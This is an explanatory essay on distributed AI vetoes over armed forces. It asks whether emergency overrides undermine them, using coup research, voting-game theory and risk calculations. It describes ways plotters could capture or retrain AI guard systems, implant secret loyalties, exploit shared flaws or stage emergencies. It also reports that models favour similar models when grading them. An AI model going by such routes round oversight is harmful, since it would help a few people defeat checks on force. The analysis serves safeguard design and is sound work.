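# Emergency overrides and distributed AI vetoes: does any override path destroy the guarantee?

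## Distributed veto power over armed AI systems: background

A distributed veto lets each of several independent parties block an action by refusing to cooperate. The parties may be officials, courts, companies or AI systems. Some researchers have proposed distributed vetoes for states that hand much of their military and police work to AI, to stop a small group from using automated forces to seize power. Such a state must also be able to act fast in an emergency. An override that allows this may also be used by plotters, but without one, a government may scrap the vetoes the first time they block something urgent.

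### The check that automation removes

Political scientists define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by people inside a regime to seize executive power, backed by at least the threat of violence. The planners rarely carry the weapons themselves. They need soldiers to take the airport and the broadcaster, officials to carry out the decrees, and police to at least stay in their stations, and any of these people can refuse.

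This check works, but unevenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a book review by the political scientist Emily VanMeter. Plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening. An officer's choice whether to support a coup therefore depends a good deal on what he expects other officers to do, and plotters often win by making the outcome look settled. In mature democracies, these expectations work against plotters because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Military coup attempts are rare there.

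People can also refuse quietly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites officials and soldiers who delay carrying out plainly unlawful orders, and the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Large bureaucracies are slow even when nobody in them objects, and that slowness has limited leaders' ability to impose their will.

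Automation could take these people out of the chain. Forethought describes several ways this might happen once militaries field fully autonomous weapons in large numbers, which would need AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. A head of state, as formal commander-in-chief, could insist that the weapons obey him, and their makers could train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person that testing fails to reveal. Somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else could break into many systems at once, especially if the systems share software and therefore its flaws. A small group might also secretly build a robot force, which a veto over the state's existing forces would not cover.

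Legal limits on armed AI systems are weak. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and Forethought notes that the government could rescind it at any time. However, the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon has brought the subject to Congress's attention.

One remedy is to design military AI systems to refuse some orders. In 2025 these systems followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for their legality. Forethought wants autonomous weapons that would sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is lawful, but concedes that people may be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgement. Soldiers can each decide separately whether to refuse an order, whereas an order worded well enough to get past one copy of an AI model will probably get past the other copies too. This is the main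 reason to distribute the veto among several systems or people that do not share a maker, a commander or a flaw.

### Counterbalancing and De Bruin's evidence

Rulers who distrust their armies have long done something similar with human forces, a practice called counterbalancing. They keep several armed organisations independent of one another so that each can resist a coup by another. A ruler might keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the regular army. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin stresses that these forces answer to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters must take. Jin (2024) recounts in *Coup-proofing* that when Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang tried to seize power in Gabon in 2019, forces that normally answer to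 the interior minister, including the national gendarmerie, did much to defeat him.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested the strategy with sixteen case studies and new data on security forces across countries and over time. She expanded the article into a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), compiling its data from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press reports and coup participants' memoirs (De Bruin, 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The dataset in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment. Many earlier studies had looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in office, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra forces had kept them there, but De Bruin also examined failures.

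De Bruin's main positive finding is that a coup attempt is less likely to succeed against a ruler who counterbalances. In case studies of twelve failed coups and four successful ones, she found some support for the explanation that members of the counterweight have their own reasons to fight, since a new regime would see them as a threat and might demote or disband them. She found less support for another explanation, that the leaders of separate forces seldom meet and so cannot easily plot together. She also checked whether the strength of the army could explain the result and found it only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or coup success.

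Counterbalancing does not, however, go with fewer coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force. De Bruin attributes this to soldiers' resentment of a rival for money, standing and the ruler's trust. As The Strategy Bridge points out, she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers who already face a high risk of a coup create new forces. The kind of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of an attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police show no statistically significant relationship with it. Her comparison of four countries only partly fits this pattern. Counterbalancing worked in Sierra Leone and Cuba, which had built paramilitary police, and failed in Mali, which had built a militia, but it also failed in Ghana, which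 had built a presidential guard.

Armed counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to lead to civil war, though few attempts do. The book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and another in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

Other studies have used different measures and reached different results. According to Jin's summary of the field, Powell (2012) found no significant link between the number of effective ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes, but found that paramilitary forces made attempts less likely to occur and less likely to succeed. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that the likelihood of coups rises again once a country has more than two equally strong military organisations. There is thus reasonable evidence that counterweights help to defeat coups, but much less that they deter them.

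It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. De Bruin studied conventional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. She did not study self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the law denies him, and a guard that answers to the president would not obviously stop him from doing so. The mechanism she favours also depends on self-interest, since guardsmen fight because they would lose their posts under a new regime. An AI system has no post to lose, so designers would have to create the disposition to resist through training, law or hardware. The resentment might also be weaker because machines have no pride to injure, although the officers who lose command of them could still be resentful.

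### What Forethought proposes for military AI

The 2025 proposals start from the principle that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to follow it is to keep the ordinary military hierarchy and put each small group of autonomous weapons under its own lower-ranking officer. A general who wanted a large force would then have to go through many subordinate officers, whose ability to refuse orders would remain a check even after autonomous weapons had replaced the soldiers.

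Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act as one coordinated body, but only if several people approve its orders before they take effect. The number of approvers could grow with the stakes, so that a change of strategic objectives would need more of them than a routine movement. A court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

Dividing command in these ways does little good if someone secretly controls the weapons. Forethought therefore recommends several independent providers, with production balanced so that no single provider's systems would be enough for a coup. But if all the providers rely on AI from a single developer, that developer could subvert every product at once, so the AI that designs and pilots the weapons must also come from several developers.

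The remaining safeguard is a remote off-switch in human hands. It would be hard-coded, so it would work even if the weapon's neural network behaved badly in a situation its training had not covered. Whoever holds the switch could also disarm the machines that would have resisted a coup, even though the power only to halt a force looks safer than the power to command one. The choice of holder therefore matters as much as the engineering.

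More tentatively, the report suggests banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection. A coup that required force against citizens would then depend on soldiers, who can refuse.

Forethought is quite uncertain about which rules would work best and accepts that a powerful leader could strip many of them away. But it argues that some protections are hard for one side to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, and that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up. It also warns that overcautious rules reduce productivity and so give a power-seeking leader a pretext for removing them. The later policy paper lists similar measures for autonomous weapons: a cap on the force that any one human can command, authorisation by several parties,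 and geofencing, which confines a weapon to set areas. Its author prefers safeguards that do little to reduce military capability, arguing that a democracy must also survive competition from abroad.

### Partition and concurrence

These proposals use two designs, which fail in opposite ways. Partition divides security functions among separate AI systems so that none controls enough force alone. Examples include small commands under separate officers and weapons from several providers. A concurrence rule lets an action proceed only if all the named systems or parties agree, such as when several people must approve it, with or without a judicial veto.

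Suppose three AI systems from three developers guard a capital. Under partition, each system alone controls the armed vehicles in its own district. System A runs those around parliament, system B those at the airport and the bridges, and system C those at the ministries and the broadcaster. A plotter who gains control of A can immediately use a third of the force. B cannot stop A's vehicles by refusing to cooperate, so parliament is safe only if B and C send their own vehicles against them.

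Under a concurrence rule, no armed vehicle in the city moves until A, B and C have all approved. If the plotter controls only A, he can no longer attack anyone, but he does have a veto. If a rebel army unit marches on parliament, he can use A to keep every defending vehicle parked.

Suppose, for illustration, that each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling into a plotter's hands and a 5 per cent chance of blocking a lawful order by mistake. Under the concurrence rule, the plotter needs all three systems and has a one in a thousand chance of getting them (0.1³). But a lawful order has about a 14 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.95³), because any of the three can block it. Under partition, the plotter has a 27 per cent chance of gaining at least one system (1 − 0.9³) and a 2.8 per cent chance of gaining at least two. A lawful order that a single system can carry out has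 only a 5 per cent chance of failing.

The concurrence rule's advantage against the plotter depends on the three systems being compromised independently. If one hidden flaw lets him compromise all three at once, his chance of controlling the whole force rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

De Bruin's evidence concerns partition. A presidential guard and an army do not countersign each other's orders; the guard protects the ruler by being able and willing to fight. A concurrence rule requires less of its members, who need only withhold consent, but more of the weapons, which must be physically unable to act until every approval has arrived. Otherwise, they could be used despite a refusal.

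### Overrides, bypasses and two rival arguments

Suppose the city has adopted the concurrence rule and a rebel unit really is marching on parliament. System B misclassifies the unit's march as an authorised exercise and withholds its approval. This is a wrong refusal, a veto of an action that was lawful and needed.

The law may let the prime minister and the chief justice jointly send out the defending vehicles without B's consent. This power is an override, because the rules themselves allow action without the consent they normally require. If the law provides no override, the defence ministry may order engineers to retrain B overnight or replace it with a more compliant model. This is an improvised bypass, a way around the vetoes that no rule provides.

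Capture means gaining the use of a system or an office for an illegitimate end. Hacking B is capture, and so is bribing, threatening or deceiving the people who run it. Capture can also use legal means. A president who plans to stay in power unlawfully can first appoint a loyal friend as chief justice, which secures one of the two signatures that the override needs.

According to the weakest-path argument, a system's protection is limited by the easiest route to the forbidden action. Suppose plotters must capture three AI systems to use the normal route but only two officials to use the override. If the officials are easier to capture, the city is only as well protected as two officials can make it, however sound the AI systems are.

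According to the rigidity argument, a system with no override will eventually block something urgent, and the people in charge will then bypass or abolish it. Whatever they improvise in the crisis will lack the limits that a lawful override could have included, and it may remain in place afterward.

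## When an override removes a veto, and which guarantee is lost

By definition, an override ends the veto of any party whose consent it does not require, however hard the override is to use. But people can want several kinds of protection from a veto, and an override need not remove them all.

### Simple games and veto players

Voting theorists describe rules of this kind as simple games. A simple game consists of a set of players and a list of winning coalitions, the groups that can pass a proposal if all their members support it. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016) set out the standard conditions in *Characterization of threshold functions*: all the players together win, a coalition with no members loses, and a winning coalition still wins when more players join. A simple game can therefore be specified by listing only its minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any one member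 left.

A player has a veto if and only if he belongs to every winning coalition. If any winning coalition excludes him, its members can act over his objection.

In the United Nations Security Council, for example, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, if we ignore abstentions. Each minimal winning coalition therefore consists of those five and any four of the other ten countries, and France belongs to all 210 of these coalitions. Freixas and colleagues show that a weighted vote gives the same result, with seven votes for each permanent member, one for each of the others and a quota of 39. If France votes no, the other fourteen countries have only 38 votes.

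In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) applies nearly the same idea to constitutions. He defines veto players as the individuals or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change, and adds that whether to welcome their vetoes depends on whether one likes the status quo. For armed AI systems, the status quo is usually that the weapons stay where they are. This helps a country whose own commander is plotting a coup but endangers one whose parliament is under attack.

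### Adding an emergency key

Suppose the city's armed vehicles, which cannot move without the approval of AI systems A, B and C, also need an order from a commander, H. There is one minimal winning coalition, {H, A, B, C}, and each member has a veto. The legislature then gives an emergency key to an official, E, and lets H and E act together without the AI systems. The minimal winning coalitions are now {H, A, B, C} and {H, E}. A, B and C do not belong to {H, E}, so all three have lost their vetoes. H belongs to both coalitions and keeps his. E has not gained a veto, since H can still act without him if the AI systems agree.

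Making the override harder to use would not change this result. *The topology of simple games* (2025) describes the sum of two games, in which a coalition wins if it wins in either game. An override combines the normal rule and the emergency rule in this way, and a player has a veto in the sum only if it has one in both games. Even if the legislature required E, ten judges and every member of parliament to join H, A would still have no veto. A would keep its veto only if the emergency rule also required A's consent. Drafters can therefore choose whose vetoes survive. If the emergency coalition were {H, A, E}, only B and C would lose theirs.

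The key also makes H much stronger, although he had a veto all along. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) explains the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power that counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given player left. Before the legislature creates the key, only two coalitions win, {H, A, B, C} with and without E, and both would lose if H, A, B or C left. Afterwards, nine coalitions win. All nine would lose without H, and seven would lose without E, but only {H, A, B, C} would lose without A, B or C. The index gives every combination of players the same weight, so it describes their formal positions and cannot predict how a crisis would go.

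Any one of the AI systems can still block an order, but only if E also refuses. The value of A's veto therefore depends on how likely E is to refuse an unlawful order.

It also matters that H belongs to both coalitions. If E and a general, G, could act without him, {H, A, B, C} and {E, G} would have no member in common, and each could lawfully send the same vehicles in opposite directions. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Computability of simple games*, call a game proper if the players outside a winning coalition can never win on their own, and note that any game with a veto player is proper. They add that designers may sometimes want two separate teams to be able to do the same job, for reliability. Such redundancy is sensible for a fire brigade, but in an armed force it would create two rival commands.

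### Absolute, probabilistic and procedural guarantees

Under an absolute guarantee, the vehicles cannot leave unless A, B and C all consent. This must hold in every possible case, so a single winning coalition without A makes the guarantee false, even if nobody ever uses that coalition. Miller (2000) notes in *Veto Games* that even a president whose veto only a unanimous legislature can override is weaker than one with an absolute veto.

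A probabilistic guarantee requires only that the chance of an unlawful attack stay below some limit, say one in a thousand a year. An override gives plotters a second route to an attack and can push the chance over the limit. The increase depends on how likely plotters are to capture each route and on whether the same plot would capture both.

An override might even strengthen a check. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto, which Congress can override, partly by arguing that a president would use it more readily than an absolute one. Someone afraid to defeat a law on his own might still send it back for reconsideration, knowing that it would fail only if a good many legislators agreed with him. Hamilton observed that the British king had not used his absolute veto for a very long time, while New York's council, whose veto could be overridden,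 had used it freely and often successfully. Something similar could happen with AI systems. Engineers who fear that one wrong refusal would leave parliament undefended may train the systems to approve almost anything. If officials can correct a wrong refusal, the engineers can make the systems stricter with less risk. This is a guess about engineers' incentives.

A procedural guarantee is that the vehicles cannot leave quickly or secretly. It does not require a veto. Tsebelis recalls that Britain's House of Lords, which can only delay bills, has killed some by holding them up until an election. An override can keep this guarantee if, for example, H and E must notify parliament and wait an hour before the vehicles move. The waiting period is likely to be dropped first, because an emergency override is meant to allow fast action. Notifying parliament takes much less time and gives a coup's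 opponents a chance to organise before the outcome looks settled, but it is of little use if the notice arrives at the same time as the vehicles.

The absolute guarantee is the only one that an override defeats by definition. H and E might defeat the others as well, but that depends on who E is, who appointed him, and what he and H must do before the vehicles move.

### Shutdowns, tie-breaks, amendments and replacements

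A shutdown, which can only stop the vehicles, threatens the vetoes less than an override that can send them out. If an official, K, holds an off-switch, the vehicles can act only if H, A, B and C agree and K does not use it. In effect, K joins every winning coalition, so the off-switch adds a veto without removing any.

A tie-break settles a vote in which the two sides are equal. The American vice president votes in the Senate only when its hundred members split evenly. His vote can complete a majority, but it takes away no senator's veto, because no senator has one. He also plays no part in overriding a president's veto, since, as *Simple games with minimum* (2025) points out, a two-thirds vote of a hundred senators cannot end in a tie. A tie-break has no use under a concurrence rule, because a single refusal blocks the order. If A and B approve an order and C refuses, an official with the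 power to "resolve the deadlock" would have the power to override C's veto.

An override sets aside one refusal and leaves the veto in place for the next order, but an amendment changes the list of winning coalitions for good. A veto is therefore no more secure than the procedure for amending the rule that creates it. Until the mid-1980s, the European Community's Council of Ministers made decisions unanimously under an informal agreement, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 let a qualified majority decide instead. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Those governments had agreed to give up their vetoes, but if H could amend the concurrence rule by decree, A, B and C would have vetoes only until he did so.

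A government may also reach the same result under a different rule that never gave the objector a veto. When François Mitterrand was president of France and faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures in Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto, so his veto over ordinances did not let him block the policy. Similarly, A's veto over attack orders would be of little use if H could send the same vehicles to the same square on an exercise.

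Replacement is harder to detect because it leaves the list of winning coalitions unchanged. If H orders engineers to retrain A until it approves whatever he wants, A still belongs to every winning coalition and formally keeps its veto. Tsebelis's theory explains why this veto has no effect. If three political parties sit on a line from left to right, any change that both outer parties prefer to the status quo also suits the party between them, so giving the middle party a veto makes no difference. Tsebelis calls such a veto player absorbed, and a French president who belongs to the parliamentary majority is one example.

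Three AI systems trained on similar data to follow similar instructions could agree so closely that the city would in effect have one machine veto instead of three, even if nobody had tampered with them. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that change becomes harder as veto players grow more numerous or further apart in their views. For anyone designing a concurrence rule, the distance between the systems' views probably matters more than the number of systems.

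### The two-thirds override in the United States

The US president keeps substantial power even though Congress can override his veto. Powers models federal lawmaking as a simple game with 537 players: the president, the vice president, 100 senators and 435 representatives. A bill can pass with the support of the president, 218 representatives and 51 votes in the Senate, where the vice president may cast the last one. Without the president, it needs 290 representatives and 67 senators. So no player has a strict veto, not even the president. Yet Powers proves that the president ranks above every other player on any power index. Passing a bill without him takes 72 more representatives and at least 16 more senators.

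The procedure adds further obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) explains that each chamber must take a recorded vote. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if it fails to override, the other doesn't vote. An override therefore takes time and happens in public. In 2020 Donald Trump vetoed the annual defence bill on 23 December, and Congress finished overriding him on 1 January. The delay and the recorded votes make a strong procedural guarantee, but the process would be far too slow for a city with a rebel unit on its way to parliament.

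Congress has overridden only 112 of the 2,599 vetoes since 1789, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be 'Mr Veto'*, from November 2026. The total includes pocket vetoes, which occur when Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to sign a bill are up and he leaves it unsigned. Congress cannot override a pocket veto, so the president's veto is absolute in those cases. An emergency override would have the same defect if it depended on a body that could not meet during an emergency.

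The low rate is weak evidence about how strong the veto is, because presidents may avoid vetoes that they expect to be overridden. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) provides a better test by comparing American governors' budget requests with the budgets that legislatures passed for the fiscal years 1987 to 2011. Thirty-seven states require two-thirds of legislators to override a governor, seven require three-fifths and six require a simple majority. Governors came closer to getting what they had asked for where the threshold was higher, especially if their views were far from the legislature's. States with different thresholds may differ in other ways too, though this pattern held up across many versions of the analysis. The result suggests that a veto still gives some protection when it can be overridden, and gives more when overriding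 it is harder.

Miller's model helps explain this. Nine legislators sit on a line at points 1 to 9, and each prefers whichever policy is nearer to his own point. Existing policy is at 0, and the president wants to keep it there. Without a veto, the majority enacts 5, the middle legislator's position. If six votes can override a veto, the decisive legislator is the one at 4, whose vote completes the six. He is nearer to 5 than to 0, so the legislature still gets 5. If an override takes eight votes, the decisive legislator is at 2 and will accept nothing beyond 4. If it takes all nine, the legislator at 1 is decisive and will accept nothing beyond 2. Under an absolute veto, policy stays at 0.

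In this example, the two-thirds rule doesn't protect the president's veto because too few legislators share his preference for the existing policy. An override threshold protects a veto only if enough of those voting share the veto holder's objection. A two-thirds rule would therefore do little to stop plotters who could fill the override body with their supporters.

Attendance also matters because the two-thirds requirement applies only to members who vote. An override in a full House takes 290 votes, but with a bare quorum of 218 members voting, 146 would be enough. Somebody who could keep opponents out of the chamber would therefore reduce the number of votes needed. An override rule could instead require a fraction of all members, so that every absence would count as a vote against the override. Tsebelis calculates that if a rule requires half of all members and a third are away, three-quarters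 of those present must agree.

Rules can also leave it unclear which coalitions win. In June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing Trump to halt military action against Iran. As Zengerle reports in *U.S. Senate votes to halt Iran war in latest rebuke of Trump*, the 1973 War Powers Resolution does not require the president's signature on such a measure, but the White House insisted that it was unconstitutional and not binding. The dispute was therefore over whether bare majorities in both chambers could act without the president. Politicians can leave such a question to the courts for months, but the makers of an armed AI system have to settle in advance whose orders it will accept.

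The president's veto also gets some of its strength from fear of the president. In December 2025 Congress unanimously passed bills to support a water pipeline in Colorado and a flood control project in Florida, and Trump vetoed both. *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects* (Barron, 2026) reports that the next month only 248 representatives voted to override the Colorado veto, of the 285 votes needed. The Florida vote, 236 to 188, also fell short of two-thirds. According to AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado*, Republicans chose to avoid a fight with the president in an election year.

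With an AI veto, the same fear would probably favour the override instead. A president wants his veto to stand, and he can reward and punish the legislators who vote on it. An AI system that refuses an order cannot offer favours to anyone, while the commander who gave the order has power over careers and wants the override. E, or a committee in E's place, would be under pressure to agree, so a threshold that has worked well for presidents might protect A, B and C much less.

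## The weakest-path argument, premise by premise

According to the weakest-path argument, an override destroys the protection of a distributed veto. The argument depends on four premises: (1) plotters choose the easiest route to the action they want; (2) whoever captures the override can do whatever the vetoes forbid; (3) the override is easier to capture than all the vetoing systems together; and (4) plotters can fake or provoke the emergency that unlocks it. The argument applies to every possible override only if all four premises hold for each one, and for some overrides at least one premise is false.

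### Plotters choose the easiest route

Suppose the commander, H, is himself the plotter. He can move the vehicles with the approval of A, B and C or with E's emergency key. Each route has a capture cost, which is whatever H must spend in money, time and risk of exposure to gain the consent he lacks. The city's protection is the minimum capture cost over all routes:

protection = min(cost of capturing A, B and C together, cost of capturing E)

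If capturing the three AI systems would take H fifteen months of secret work and capturing E would take three, the city's protection is three months. It would still be three months if engineers made the AI systems ten times harder to corrupt. But if capturing E would take twenty months and capturing the AI systems still took fifteen, the protection would be fifteen months, and on this measure the override would not reduce it.

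The easiest path sets the least effort a plotter needs to succeed. A plotter who misjudges the difficulty of the paths or overlooks one may use more. Relying on such mistakes would be unwise, since Forethought expects that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

The easiest route also depends on who is plotting. A president who appoints E can obtain the key by making an appointment, but may have no way to influence how the AI systems are trained. The head of the company that trained A can easily corrupt A, but may be unable to corrupt E. Designers therefore have to find the easiest route for each likely plotter. For example, an override held by judges might be safe from the company but not from the president who chose them.

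### What a captured override permits

Since an override removes vetoes, this premise is partly true by definition. But an override need not permit everything that the vetoes forbid.

Software offers an example of a narrow override. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, discusses rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and record the results on it. Software called a proof system checks the results, and a rollup may also have a security council, a group of people who can override the software. At "stage 0", a simple majority of the council can overturn any result. At "stage 1", this takes at least three-quarters of the members. At "stage 2", the council can act only when the software has a provable bug, for example when two proof systems disagree, and it can then only choose between the systems' answers. Someone who captured a stage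 2 council could not impose an answer of their own.

An override over armed force is harder to limit in this way. The legislature might let H and E send vehicles only to defend parliament, and only for six hours. This would stop them from using the override to attack a distant province or to occupy the city for a month. But vehicles surrounding parliament to defend it would be in the same positions as in a coup. An override broad enough to rescue parliament is probably also broad enough to threaten it, so the premise is close to true for the case that matters most here.

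### Whether the override is easier to capture

Most of the argument's force comes from the claim that the override is the easier target. Suppose there are *k* AI systems, plotters have a chance *q* of capturing each one in a given year, and they have a chance *p* of capturing the override. If all these events are independent, the yearly risk that plotters gain at least one complete route is:

risk = 1 − (1 − *q*^*k*)(1 − *p*)

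Here *q*^*k* is the chance that they capture all the AI systems, and the product is the chance that both routes hold. With *q* = 0.1, *k* = 3 and no override, the risk is 0.001. An override with *p* = 0.02 raises the risk to about 0.021, nearly all of it from the override. An override with *p* = 0.0001 raises it only to about 0.0011.

These results hardly depend on whether the two routes are independent. The total risk is at least that of the riskier route and at most the sum of the two, so with *p* = 0.02 it lies between 0.020 and 0.021.

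An override that is exactly as hard to capture as the three AI systems leaves most of the protection in place under both formulas. It does no harm under the minimum-cost formula, because the easiest route is no easier than before. It roughly doubles the risk under the probability formula, to 0.002, because plotters have two chances instead of one.

Overrides that are hard to capture are possible, at least in theory. Buterin gives each member of a security council an independent 10 per cent chance of "breaking", meaning that the member would both approve what it should refuse and refuse what it should approve. A council that needs four of its seven members then has a 0.27 per cent chance of having enough broken members to force a wrong decision. If it needs six of eight, the chance is only 0.0023 per cent. The comparable figure for the three AI systems is 0.1 per cent, so the six-of-eight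 council would be about forty times less likely to be captured than the systems it overrides. Giving it the emergency override would raise the yearly risk from 0.100 per cent to about 0.102 per cent.

The claim that any override destroys the protection is therefore too strong. An override key held by one corruptible official does destroy it, but an override that is as hard to capture as the main route does not.

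Requiring more signatures protects against plotters but makes the override less dependable in a real emergency. Three broken members out of eight are enough to block a council like this, and on Buterin's assumptions the chance of at least three is 3.8 per cent. The four-of-seven council has only a 0.27 per cent chance of failing to act.

Buterin also warns that council members are not really independent, since they could collude, or someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. He wants enough members from outside the main organisation to block a decision, but considers even this far from perfect. If a president had a 1 per cent chance each year of intimidating the whole council at once, *p* would be at least 0.01 however many members the council had. This is ten times the risk from the three AI systems, so the override would again be the weakest path.

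Removing the override is not automatically safer either. L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, points out that a team can easily launch a very unsafe stage 2 project if its proof system is experimental. Which stage is safest depends on the probabilities of bugs and corrupt council members, which L2BEAT calls subjective. By Buterin's formulas, a rollup is safer without the council only if its proof system has less than about a 0.0024 per cent chance of failing. This comparison favours overrides more than the city's case would, because Buterin's council can also correct the proof system's false results, while E's key only adds a way to send out the vehicles.

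### Staged and provoked emergencies

If E alone decides whether an emergency exists, a plotter who has captured E does not need to fake one. The premise matters only when the override also depends on a condition that E does not control, such as a court finding that the city is under attack. Then *p* is the chance of capturing the key multiplied by the chance that plotters who have it can also satisfy the condition. If the chance of capturing the key is 0.02, the yearly risk would be about 0.011 if those plotters could satisfy the condition half the time, and about 0.002 if they could do so only one time in twenty.

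In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses advanced AI to carry out a devastating cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, which people blame on a foreign power, and then invokes emergency powers. Plotters can also wait for a real emergency, as rulers with constitutional emergency powers have done. If a real emergency happens in three years out of ten, the emergency condition will stop well-prepared plotters in at most the other seven.

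Some conditions are harder to fake. Suppose the override works only when two of the three AI systems approve an order and the third refuses. A staged blackout would not meet this condition by itself, and a plotter who had captured E would normally also have to capture two of the AI systems. The chance of capturing exactly two is 0.027, so with *p* = 0.02 for E, the override would raise the yearly risk from 0.0010 to only about 0.0015. But the override would be useless if all three systems wrongly refused.

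A faked emergency could also work without any override. If A, B and C all rely on the same false reports of a rebel advance, they may all approve the order the plotter wants. How much this matters depends on how often the three systems fail together.

### When the AI systems share a flaw

Suppose that in any year there is a 0.03 chance that plotters find one flaw that lets them capture all three AI systems at once. The risk through the normal route becomes 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001, or about 0.031, even without an override. Adding an override with *p* = 0.02 raises the total to about 0.050.

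| Override | Chance of capture (*p*) | Yearly risk, independent AI systems | Yearly risk, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0010 | 0.0310 |
| Six of eight members | 0.00002 | 0.0010 | 0.0310 |
| Very secure | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0311 |
| Four of seven members | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.0336 |
| One official | 0.02 | 0.0210 | 0.0503 |

The lone official adds about 0.02 to the risk in both cases. This is about 95 per cent of the total when the AI systems are independent, but less than 40 per cent when they share the flaw. If they share it, abolishing the override would leave the larger risk, the flaw itself, in place. Adding more AI systems would not help much either, because even ten systems with the same flaw would leave a risk of 0.03.

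Engineers have studied a similar problem since at least the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. This is much more reliable than a single program if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do fail independently.

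Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs passed all of the million tests, and the others each passed more than 99 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

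The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Using two universities did not prevent this, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

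Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million further tests, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

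Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three decide by majority, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The vote removed mistakes that only one member of a group had made, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times by itself. It could not remove mistakes that two members shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent.

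### Shared errors of judgement

A, B and C would have to judge whether an order is lawful, which is more like answering a hard question than writing a program. Language models often give the same wrong answers to such questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one dataset of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

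Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This could matter if H uses an AI system to draft his orders, because a guard similar to that system might accept its reasoning too readily.

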